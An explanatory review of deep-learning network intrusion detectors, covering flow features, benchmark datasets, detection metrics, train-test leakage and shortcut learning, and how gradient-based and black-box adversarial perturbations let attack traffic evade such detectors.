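# Deep-Learning Intrusion Detectors under Adversarial and Environmental Change: Why They Fail, and What Hybrid Training and Ensembles Achieve

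## Network traffic as a detector reads it, and how detection is scored

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Attacks include scanning a machine for open ports, guessing passwords, and flooding a web server until it stops responding. The oldest systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. For more than two decades, researchers have also trained neural networks and other statistical models to tell malicious traffic from benign, and these models regularly score close to 100% on public test data.

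A detector that scores well can still miss a familiar attack once the attacker changes the timing or size of a few packets. It can also fail because the network around it has changed, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Researchers have proposed training on a mixture of clean and altered traffic, combining several models, and generating extra synthetic traffic. To judge these remedies, readers need to know what a detector receives as input and what its scores measure.

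### Signatures and learned models

A signature is a rule that describes a known attack, for example a telltale sequence of bytes in a packet. Snort, which Martin Roesch wrote in 1998 and Cisco now maintains, matches traffic against signatures, as does the newer Suricata. Feng and Sakurai (2025), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, describe signature matching as still among the most widely deployed approaches, because it is accurate on known threats and raises few false alarms. It cannot catch an attack that no rule describes, and an attacker can often evade a rule by encrypting or re-encoding packet contents.

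Learned detectors replace the hand-written rules with a model fitted to examples. A supervised classifier trains on traffic labelled benign or attack and learns to tell the two apart. An anomaly detector trains on normal traffic and flags departures from it. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that anomaly detection can catch new attacks if they change behaviour detectably, but that it raises more false alarms than signatures do.

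*NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2020) uses "anomaly-based" loosely, for systems that learn to sort traffic into attack and benign, including ordinary classifiers. But an ordinary classifier isn't designed to flag an attack that looks nothing like the ones in its training data.

Network monitoring teams lag well behind researchers in using machine learning. Only a fraction relied on it in the early 2020s, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025).

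### From packets to an alert

*Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, one of the field's standard benchmarks, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, lists a staged password-guessing attack in its timetable. On the afternoon of Tuesday 4 July 2017, a machine running Kali Linux used a tool named Patator to try passwords against a web server's remote-login service (SSH) for an hour. A single connection from such an attack can show how detection works.

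The attacker's machine sends a packet to request a connection, the server replies, the two exchange more packets, and the connection closes. A program called a flow exporter groups packets into a flow when they have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol.

CICFlowMeter, the exporter behind the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's datasets, labels the direction of a flow's first packet "forward" and the direction of the replies "backward". It normally ends a TCP flow when the closing packet arrives. UDP has no closing packet, so the exporter ends a UDP flow after a timeout. The institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* gives 600 seconds as an example.

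Suppose the attacker's machine sends 12 packets totalling 1,800 bytes, the server returns 10 packets totalling 2,600 bytes, and the exchange lasts two seconds. The exporter writes one row: duration 2 seconds, 12 forward packets, 10 backward packets, mean forward packet size 150 bytes, 11 packets per second, 2,200 bytes per second. The row has more than 80 columns in all, and the others hold the gaps between packets, counts of protocol flags and other statistics.

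The row leaves out the content the two machines sent each other. For SSH this matters little, since the content is encrypted anyway. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute the popularity of flow-based detection to encryption and growing traffic volumes, and Sarhan and colleagues add storage and privacy as reasons. Many routers can already produce simpler flow records in NetFlow, a format Cisco introduced in 1996.

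Many of the columns depend on one another. If the attacker stretches the same exchange from two seconds to four, both rates halve, because each is a total divided by the duration. If one column is changed without updating those that depend on it, the row describes traffic that no machine could send.

Before training, researchers usually delete the columns that would let a model memorise who the attacker was. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) drops addresses, ports and timestamps and keeps 82 numeric features. For its neural networks, it puts these features on a logarithmic scale and standardises them so that each has a comparable spread. When a later experiment changes a feature by "0.1", the change is in scaled units of this kind, not seconds or bytes.

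The model converts the scaled row into a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious traffic. The detector raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. Zaro scores benign flows reserved for setting the threshold and places it at the 99th percentile of their scores, so about 1% of benign flows will trigger an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

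### The models that recur

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest of these neural networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of all the values in the previous layer and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. A convolutional network slides small filters along its input to detect patterns among neighbouring values, although the order of columns in a flow record is largely a matter of convention. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM or a GRU, processes packets or flows one at a time and keeps a memory from each step to the next. A transformer relates every element of its input to every other and learns how much weight to give each relation. An autoencoder compresses a flow record through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. If it is trained only on benign traffic, a large reconstruction error marks a flow as unusual.

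Designers often join several of these, for instance convolutional layers feeding recurrent ones, into a single hybrid architecture.

Random forests and gradient boosting, which are not neural networks, serve as baselines. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. Gradient boosting, most often done with the XGBoost library, adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Zaro calls such tree ensembles the strongest and most widely used option for tables of flow features. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) builds its main evaluation on these two methods for much the same reason. A deep network that cannot match them is hard to justify, given the extra computation it needs.

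### The main datasets

Researchers can rarely share traffic from real networks, and nobody knows for certain which flows in it are malicious. Most public datasets therefore come from test networks, where researchers launch the attacks themselves and can label flows by matching times, addresses and ports to the attack schedule.

| Dataset | Origin | Records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Selection from KDD Cup 1999, which derives from a 1998 emulation of a US Air Force network | 125,973 training and 22,544 test | 41 |
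| UNSW-NB15 | UNSW Canberra test network, 2015 | 2,540,044 | 49 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity test network, five days in July 2017 | about 2.8 million | about 80 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Larger test network on Amazon's cloud, 2018 | 16,232,943 | about 80 |
| ToN-IoT (network part) | UNSW Canberra test network with internet-connected devices | 22,339,021 | 44 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS | Merger of four datasets in NetFlow format, University of Queensland, 2020 | 11,994,893 | 12 |

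NSL-KDD is by far the oldest of these datasets. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009), in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, made it by removing duplicates from the KDD Cup data and favouring records that simple classifiers often misclassified. Its attacks fall into four groups: denial of service, probing, gaining access to a machine from outside, and giving an ordinary account administrator privileges. Some of its features count events inside the connection, such as failed logins, which a flow record would not include.

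According to UNSW Canberra's *The UNSW-NB15 Dataset*, a commercial traffic generator produced both the normal activity and the nine types of attack in UNSW-NB15. ToN-IoT, from the same university, includes sensor readings and operating-system data along with network traffic, but intrusion detection studies mostly use the traffic.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity modelled the habits of 25 users to generate the benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017, then ran password guessing, denial of service, web attacks, infiltration, a botnet and port scans from Tuesday to Friday. The 2018 successor, built jointly with Canada's Communications Security Establishment, used 50 machines to attack 420 machines and 30 servers. Both datasets have corrected releases because the originals contain errors in how traffic was divided into flows and labelled.

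Sarhan and colleagues built NF-UQ-NIDS because every dataset had its own columns. They converted the original packets of UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and BoT-IoT into flow records with the same 12 NetFlow features. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) introduced a second version, easily confused with the first, that has 75,987,976 records and a longer feature list.

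### What the scores count

Every flow in a test falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is an attack that raises an alert, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that does not. A false positive (FP) is a benign flow that raises an alert, and a true negative (TN) is a benign flow that does not. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

A realistic example shows how they differ. On a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, a detector might catch 99% of attacks and raise an alert on 1% of benign flows. Each day it would find 99 attacks, miss one, and raise 9,999 false alerts, about seven a minute.

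| Measure | Formula | Value on this day |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.98% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.019 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 99% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all flows | 99% |

An analyst who opens an alert on this network has about one chance in a hundred of finding an attack. Accuracy gives no hint of the problem, and a detector that never raised an alert would do better on it, with 99.99%. Balanced accuracy gives no hint either, because it averages two rates that each look excellent. Precision and F1 expose it, but only when the test data contain attacks in a realistic proportion. If π is the share of flows that are malicious, then

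precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Attacks make up 23% of NF-UQ-NIDS. On this dataset, the detector above would reach a precision of about 97% with the same recall and FPR.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded from this arithmetic that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. For half the alerts in the example to be genuine, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per ten thousand benign flows. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Many of the studies that fix an operating point at all use an FPR of 1%, which makes models comparable but would produce more false alarms on a busy network than analysts could easily handle.

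Another common metric, the AUROC, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Because the AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would use, it can be fairly high even when the detector catches no attacks at the threshold in use.

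*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a gradient-boosting model on two attack families that had been removed from its CIC-IDS2017 training data. The model detected none of the 159 malicious flows, yet its AUROC was 0.755. Its weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, stayed above 0.97 because nearly all the test flows were benign.

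Tests with deliberately altered traffic also use the attack success rate (ASR). Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, defines it as the share of altered malicious samples that the detector labels normal. This definition includes attacks that the detector would have missed even without the alteration, so an ASR means little without the recall on the unaltered flows.

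### Three ways the traffic can change

The person running the password guesser can pad packets or pause between attempts until the detector labels the flow benign. A change chosen for its effect on the detector is called a crafted, or adversarial, perturbation.

Link congestion can alter the same flow without any such intent. Lost packets are retransmitted, which changes the flow's packet counts and duration. Sensor noise or a move to another network can have similar effects, and all of these are environmental perturbations. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that the same attack with identical settings will probably look different on different networks. Benign flows also shift, so a test of environmental change has to track false alarms as well as missed attacks.

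An attacker can also use an attack family (a group of attacks of one kind) that is missing from the training data, rather than alter a known attack. For example, a detector trained on password guessing and flooding may encounter a botnet, whose infected machines check in quietly with a controller.

Papers use "unseen attack" and "zero-day" for more than one of these situations. Zaro notes that some authors call a new way of disguising a known attack a zero-day, but reserves the term for attack families absent from training. Some definitions fall between these two. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a study on NSL-KDD, counts an attack as novel if its specific type occurs only in the test set, even though the training data contain other attacks from the same four broad groups. By this definition, 300 of the study's 1,126 attack flows are novel.

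A disguised flow stays close to the flow it came from, while a new attack family may not resemble anything in the training data. Detecting one is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the other, so each needs its own test. To test against a new perturbation method, researchers keep the attack families the same and alter the flows with a method not used in training. To test against a new family, they run a leave-one-attack-family-out test, in which they remove every flow of one family from the training data, retrain the detector, and measure its recall on that family at a fixed false-positive rate.

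## How benchmark design inflates detection scores

In many studies, researchers shuffle all the flows in a dataset, train the detector on 70 or 80% of them, and test it on the rest. This random split is sound when every flow is an independent sample, but network flows are not, because one run of an attack tool can produce thousands of them in an hour.

### One attack on both sides of the split

CIC-IDS2017 records its SSH password-guessing attack as 5,898 flows. Each attempt repeats much the same exchange, so many of the flows differ by only a few bytes or milliseconds. A random 70/30 split puts about 4,130 of the attack's flows in the training data and 1,770 in the test data.

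Most of the test flows then have close copies in the training data, so a model could label them correctly by looking up the most similar training row. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. A high score shows that the model recognises more of the same hour's attack, but it is little evidence that the model would catch password guessing on another day or with another tool.

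When a model reads sequences, the training and test sets can even contain the same flows. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) grouped the flows of CIC-IDS2017 by their endpoints and cut each group into windows of 20 consecutive flows. Two windows that start one flow apart share 19 flows, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

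Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured how the train-test split affects detection scores, using 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. They trained a gradient-boosting model twice, once with whole recordings held out for testing and once with a random split. With host addresses removed from the features, recall on attacks was 79.65% with held-out recordings and 93.65% with the random split.

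Their macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for benign and attack traffic, did not rise with it. Macro-F1 stayed at 88%, and with purely behavioural features it fell from 92.58% to 88.65% because precision on attacks dropped. Leakage can therefore greatly inflate one measure without inflating another. The held-out scores varied by six to eight points across three repetitions, so the smaller differences mean little.

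Leakage can also occur before training starts. If researchers scale the features using averages from the whole dataset, the test flows influence the training data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls preprocessing before splitting the most common defect in the detection literature.

Splitting by time helps, but it does not remove every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, points out that windows can still straddle the boundary between training and test data, and that researchers may set the alert threshold on test data.

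### Learning the testbed instead of the attack

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that separates the classes in the dataset but has no real connection to the attack. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) traces many shortcuts to how or where researchers collected the data. A random train-test split cannot reveal these shortcuts because the same patterns appear in the test data.

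A detector trained on Roy and Minu's dataset could use the source machine or the date to identify attacks. Excluding man-in-the-middle attacks, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine. The dataset's creators also recorded each kind of attack in its own period, so the date alone was a strong clue to the kind of attack.

When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the behavioural features, the gradient-boosting model's macro-F1 rose from 92.58% to 99.28%, and its recall on ARP spoofing, a man-in-the-middle attack, rose from 36% to 99.5%. They had kept every test recording out of training, but the model could still use timestamps to recognise attacks because other recordings of the same attack came from the same period.

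A multilayer perceptron used the timestamps less successfully. Its recall on ARP spoofing rose to 66%, but its overall score fell because it missed many flooding attacks in some runs. On behavioural features alone, it came within 0.04 points of both the gradient-boosting model and a random forest. Roy and Minu conclude that the features limited performance more than the choice of model did.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to examine what a trained model relies on. It queries the model, fits a decision tree that reproduces the model's answers, and prunes the tree to its most important branches so that a specialist can judge whether the rules make sense.

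One Trustee case study examined a published convolutional network that separated VPN from non-VPN traffic with nearly perfect precision and recall. It is a clear example of a neural network taking a shortcut, though the task is not intrusion detection. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched all of the network's decisions by checking three of the 784 input bytes. The non-VPN samples contained an Ethernet header that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the same byte position held different fields in the two classes. At one position, the tree was comparing a protocol number with part of a network card's address.

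Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples. The network's F1 stayed at 0.955 because other header bytes separated the classes just as well, so removing the most visible shortcut may leave the score unchanged. F1 fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes, with average recall at 0.555, close to guessing.

Moczkodan and Ragab found a subtler shortcut in a Transformer trained on CIC-IDS2017. About 73% of their windows came from conversations with fewer than 20 flows, and researchers usually fill the empty positions by repeating the last flow. This repetition gives the model a cue that is absent from real traffic. When they filled the positions with zeros and masked them, the Transformer's score dropped markedly, while the scores of the LSTM, GRU and one-dimensional convolutional network changed little. They also report a 67-fold rise in the Transformer's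 false-alarm rate, which the repeated flows had hidden and which appeared only in a leakage-free test.

The Transformer performed well on windows that needed no padding, where its macro-F1 of 0.89 was the highest of the nine models.

Moczkodan and Ragab also inspected the code of a published hybrid architecture with convolutional, LSTM and Transformer layers that reached 99.20% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. The code passed each flow to the LSTM and Transformer layers as a sequence of length one, so these layers had no sequence to learn from. The score therefore cannot be evidence that modelling sequences helps.

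### Ten pitfalls, and a detector that lost to a packet count

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten pitfalls, including leakage and shortcuts. It checks for all ten in 30 papers from leading security conferences, four of them on network intrusion detection.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the traffic that the detector will face |
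| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would be unavailable in practice |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns artefacts instead of the security problem |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | No simple or established method serves as a comparison |
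| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen scores hide failures that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are when they interpret the scores |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system, or discusses its limits, under realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

Every paper had at least three of these problems. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. Leakage through a random split counts as data snooping when the split mixes past and future traffic.

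Arp and colleagues showed why the baseline matters by comparing Kitsune, a detector built from an ensemble of autoencoders, with a simple baseline. The test data came from a small network of computers and internet-connected devices as the Mirai botnet infected it. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet, while the baseline only counted packets in a ten-second window and raised an alert when the count left its normal range. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the baseline caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

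In this recording, benign activity seems to stop as the attack begins, so a detector can identify the attack from traffic volume. A high score on a dataset this easy therefore does not justify using a complex ensemble, though Arp and colleagues do not suggest that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network.

### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

Some artefacts come from mistakes in building the dataset. CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, but a TCP connection normally closes only after both sides have sent a FIN. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the leftover packets became separate flows carrying the original connection's label. These "TCP appendices" made up 25.9% of the dataset. After they repaired CICFlowMeter, the SSH password-guessing class shrank from 5,898 flows to 2,988, so about half of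 the supposed attack flows were only the ends of connections.

Labelling flows by machine and time window, regardless of their contents, also caused problems. Most flows in the cross-site scripting class carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet class, the controller had refused two out of three connections. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted" and counted them as benign when they retrained a random forest with a 75/25 split.

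| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,980 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after, so it reflected neither the errors nor the improvement in the smaller classes. The cross-site scripting result is tentative because it rests on about seven test flows, a quarter of the 27 available.

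Engelen and colleagues also examined which features the forest used. It distinguished the appendices of different attacks by header length, packet count, minimum segment size and initial window size, which reflected the attack tools. In the original data, it recognised the botnet by reset packets, a sign of a failed connection. In the corrected data, the absence of reset packets became an important botnet feature. This absence has little to do with what a botnet does, so a corrected dataset can still contain shortcuts.

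One fault was in the DoS Hulk tool, which was meant to exhaust the web server by holding connections open. The version used asked the server to close them instead. Hulk is the largest attack class in the dataset, and Engelen and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use it as intended.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. They found further errors in how the creators of both datasets ran the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. They also published corrected data and labelling code.

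### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos tested how much of the usual detection score remains when no attack campaign appears in both the training and test data. The study used UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CNS-IDS2017, which is Liu and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS2017.

Campos first reproduced the usual results on CIC-IDS2017. With a random 70/30 split, a random forest trained only to separate attacks from benign traffic reached an F1 of 0.997, matching an earlier study. Ten-fold cross-validation, which rotates the test portion through the shuffled data, gave 0.999.

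In the strict test, Campos trained on all but one campaign, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each campaign. The datasets do not label campaigns, so some of the held-out groups are whole days. An attack type needs at least two campaigns before one can be held out, so Campos merged similar types. For example, five denial-of-service tools became one class, and password guessing over SSH and over FTP became another.

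The table gives the best two-class result for each CIC dataset, across random forests and XGBoost models of several tree depths. The false-positive rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy. The last column gives the best F1 for models that also classified the type of attack.

| Dataset | Best two-class model | Recall | FPR | F1, two classes | F1, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
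| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 47.4% | 2.8% | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CNS-IDS2017 (corrected) | XGBoost | 91.2% | about 0.4% | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 68.6% | 14.2% | 0.767 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. The random forest did worse than XGBoost, with an F1 of 0.519 at best. When the task was to name the attack, the detector had to recognise password guessing over SSH after training on guessing over FTP, or the reverse. It identified only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

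The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 reflects more than leakage. The held-out campaigns often used tools that were missing from the training data, which made the strict test harder. Campos also limited the depth of the trees and removed part of the benign training traffic, but did neither for the random-split baseline. The result still shows that a near-perfect score on this dataset is little evidence of how well a detector will perform on the next campaign.

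With corrected data, the best F1 in Campos's test rose from 0.596 to 0.949. Overall accuracy barely changed in Engelen and colleagues' test, but it was already 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement. One plausible reason for the difference is that artefacts help a model when the test contains the same campaign it was trained on, and mislead it otherwise. The version of CNS-IDS2017 that Campos used also keeps only successful attacks, which may be easier to recognise.

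The results differed again on UNSW-NB15, where the random forest still reached a balanced accuracy of 99.3% for two classes with campaigns held out. With all ten classes, its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2%, and XGBoost's fell from 96.9% to 25.4%. The models consistently recognised only benign traffic and one attack class, "Generic", and they labelled many denial-of-service and shellcode flows as exploits. Even the 99.3% could be too high, because every class appears in all four of the dataset's groups, so holding out a group may leave traces of the commercial traffic generator in the training data.

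Campos also trained "expert" models, each to detect one attack type and treat everything else as negative. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this raised XGBoost's recall on distributed denial of service from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only about half of that expert's alerts were correct. Campos did not combine the experts, so we don't know whether their joint alerts would be more reliable.

The models' fairly high recall on cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was suspicious. In this attack, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and analysts normally recognise it from the text of a web request, which a flow record lacks. Campos suspects that the models learned packet timings, flow lengths or byte counts that resulted from how the dataset's creators staged the attack. If so, they would probably miss the same attack from a different tool. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits what Engelen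 and colleagues found in the 2017 data, where most flows labelled as cross-site scripting contained no attack.

### From the 2017 testbed to the 2018 one

Campos also trained detectors on one of the two original CIC datasets and tested them on the other. The datasets share features and most of their attack tools but come from different test networks. A later section covers other studies of detectors moved between networks. These are the two-class results, with false-positive rates calculated as before.

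| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7.1% | 0.517 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32.1% | 0.430 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 20.9% | 0.274 |

The random forest trained on 2017 data had a precision of 0.897 on the 2018 data, but attacks made up 58% of that sample because Campos had discarded most of the benign flows. On the network from the previous section, where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, only about one alert in 1,600 would be genuine at the same recall and false-positive rate.

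This forest also scored slightly higher on the 2018 data than the best model trained within that dataset under the strict test (0.776 against 0.767), even though a new network should be harder. A likely explanation is that the transferred model was trained on examples of nearly every attack type, while the strict test sometimes withheld the only campaign that used a particular tool. A single score can therefore mix two different kinds of difficulty, a change of network and a withheld attack.

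### Reading a defence tested on a random split

Campos's strict and cross-dataset tests show how much the benchmarks can inflate a detector's score, but they used only tree ensembles, so they do not identify a weakness specific to neural networks. A neural network's score might fall more or less than XGBoost's under the same tests, but Roy and Minu's near-tie gives no reason to expect it to avoid a drop.

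The same doubt applies to any defence whose gain is measured on a random split. Suppose researchers add perturbed flows to the training data, and recall on perturbed attacks rises from 60% to 95%. If the test flows come from the same campaigns as the training flows, the detector has already trained on altered versions of nearly identical flows. Part of the gain may come from recognising the campaign, and a random split cannot show how much.

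There is no standard correction for this inflation. The two-class score collapsed on the original CIC-IDS2017, fell much less on the corrected release, and stayed very high on UNSW-NB15. Model rankings can also change. XGBoost was better than the random forest on CIC-IDS2017 but worse on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A defence that leads by half a point when scores are around 99% may not lead under a stricter test.

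A more convincing experiment would split the data by campaign first and generate perturbed or synthetic flows only from the training part. It would then compare the defended and undefended models on the same held-out campaigns, reporting recall for each attack and the false-positive rate. It would still need to remove timestamps and host addresses, because Roy and Minu's timestamp shortcut persisted even when the data were split by recording.

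## How crafted changes make attack traffic look benign

A detector that recognises new attack campaigns may still fail against an attacker trying to evade it. Only some changes to the traffic lower the detector's score, and how well the attacker can choose them depends on what the attacker knows about the detector.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model, including its weights, and can calculate how any change to a flow record would alter the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send traffic and see how the detector responds. Some black-box methods need the detector's numerical score, while decision-based methods need only the label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, also describes a grey-box attacker, who knows the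 training data but has only a rough idea of the model's structure.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without contacting the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes perturbations against it, and uses them on the real detector. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) assumes such an attacker, who has a labelled public dataset and knows which features the target uses but never queries it.

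Outsiders rarely have white-box access, so white-box tests mainly help defenders find out how badly a model could fail. Query access is also hard to get. A NIDS normally sends its alerts to an analyst, so an attacker learns the label only if the network visibly reacts, for example by blocking the connection. Frequent probing can itself raise alerts, as *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out.

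### Many small changes that add up

The simplest detector to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each scaled feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The detector raises an alert when a flow's score is above zero. Suppose an attack flow starts with a score of 0.6, and the attacker can change 42 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. The perturbation budget ε is 0.2, so each feature can change by at most 0.2.

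Changing one feature by the full 0.2 moves the score by only 0.02. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one. Together, the 42 changes lower the score by 42 × 0.02 = 0.84, to −0.24, and the detector misses the attack.

If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel out. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of √42 × 0.02, or about 0.13. To escape detection, the flow would need a downward shift of about 4.6 standard deviations, which happens less than twice in a million tries.

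The gap between the aligned and random shifts widens as features are added. The aligned shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so with weights of equal size it grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. Good results on randomly noisy traffic are therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand crafted changes.

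### The main attack algorithms

A neural network has no single weight for each feature. It does have a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature at a particular point. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in 2014 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original flow record, y its true label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, which is large when the model gives the wrong label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. On a linear detector, FGSM produces the aligned change from the example.

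Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as an attack in 2017, takes many smaller steps of size α:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π[x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x₍ₜ₎, y))]

The symbol Π stands for a projection. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection pulls it back to the limit.

PGD's extra steps gain nothing on a linear detector because the best direction is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the attack alters the flow record. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, which makes the network linear within small regions, but with effective weights that differ from one region to the next. A single FGSM step can move the record into a region where the chosen direction no longer helps, while PGD recalculates the direction after each step.

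*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM with PGD on 246,283 test flows from a network of internet-connected devices. At ε = 0.1, FGSM cut a six-layer network's accuracy from 99.1% to 49.5%, and 40 steps of PGD cut it to 28.7%. The same attacks cut an LSTM's accuracy to 51.3% and 29.6%, respectively. Testing a defence only against FGSM can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

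Other attacks differ in what they minimise or what access to the model they need. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that remains until the label flips. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks features by their influence on the model's outputs and alters only a few of the most influential. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from the scores that the model returns for slightly different inputs. HopSkipJump needs only labels and starts from a record that the detector classifies as benign. It moves this record towards the original attack record until it reaches the decision boundary, then uses nearby queries to estimate which direction to move next.

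### Why trees need different attacks

A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output changes only when a feature crosses one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and FGSM can't use it to choose a direction for the change. Zaro notes that attackers need methods designed for trees, or black-box search. Li instead estimates a gradient for XGBoost by raising each feature by 0.001 and comparing the scores, although such a small step often won't cross a threshold.

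An attacker can fool a tree ensemble, which has no gradient, with perturbations computed on a neural network. Raj and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations against their six-layer network and applied them to a random forest. At ε = 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the network still scored 95.5%. The forest's accuracy was no lower at ε = 0.05 or 0.1.

Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's fragility to its thresholds, since a tiny change can push a feature across one. Their choice of features may also have contributed. They kept the flow identifier and timestamp among the 30 inputs and split the data at random, so the forest could have learned the timestamp shortcut that Roy and Minu found. If it did, a slight shift in the timestamp could make it misclassify traffic. They did not repeat the test without these features, so the result is weak evidence that forests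 in general are more fragile than neural networks.

### An early test using only queries

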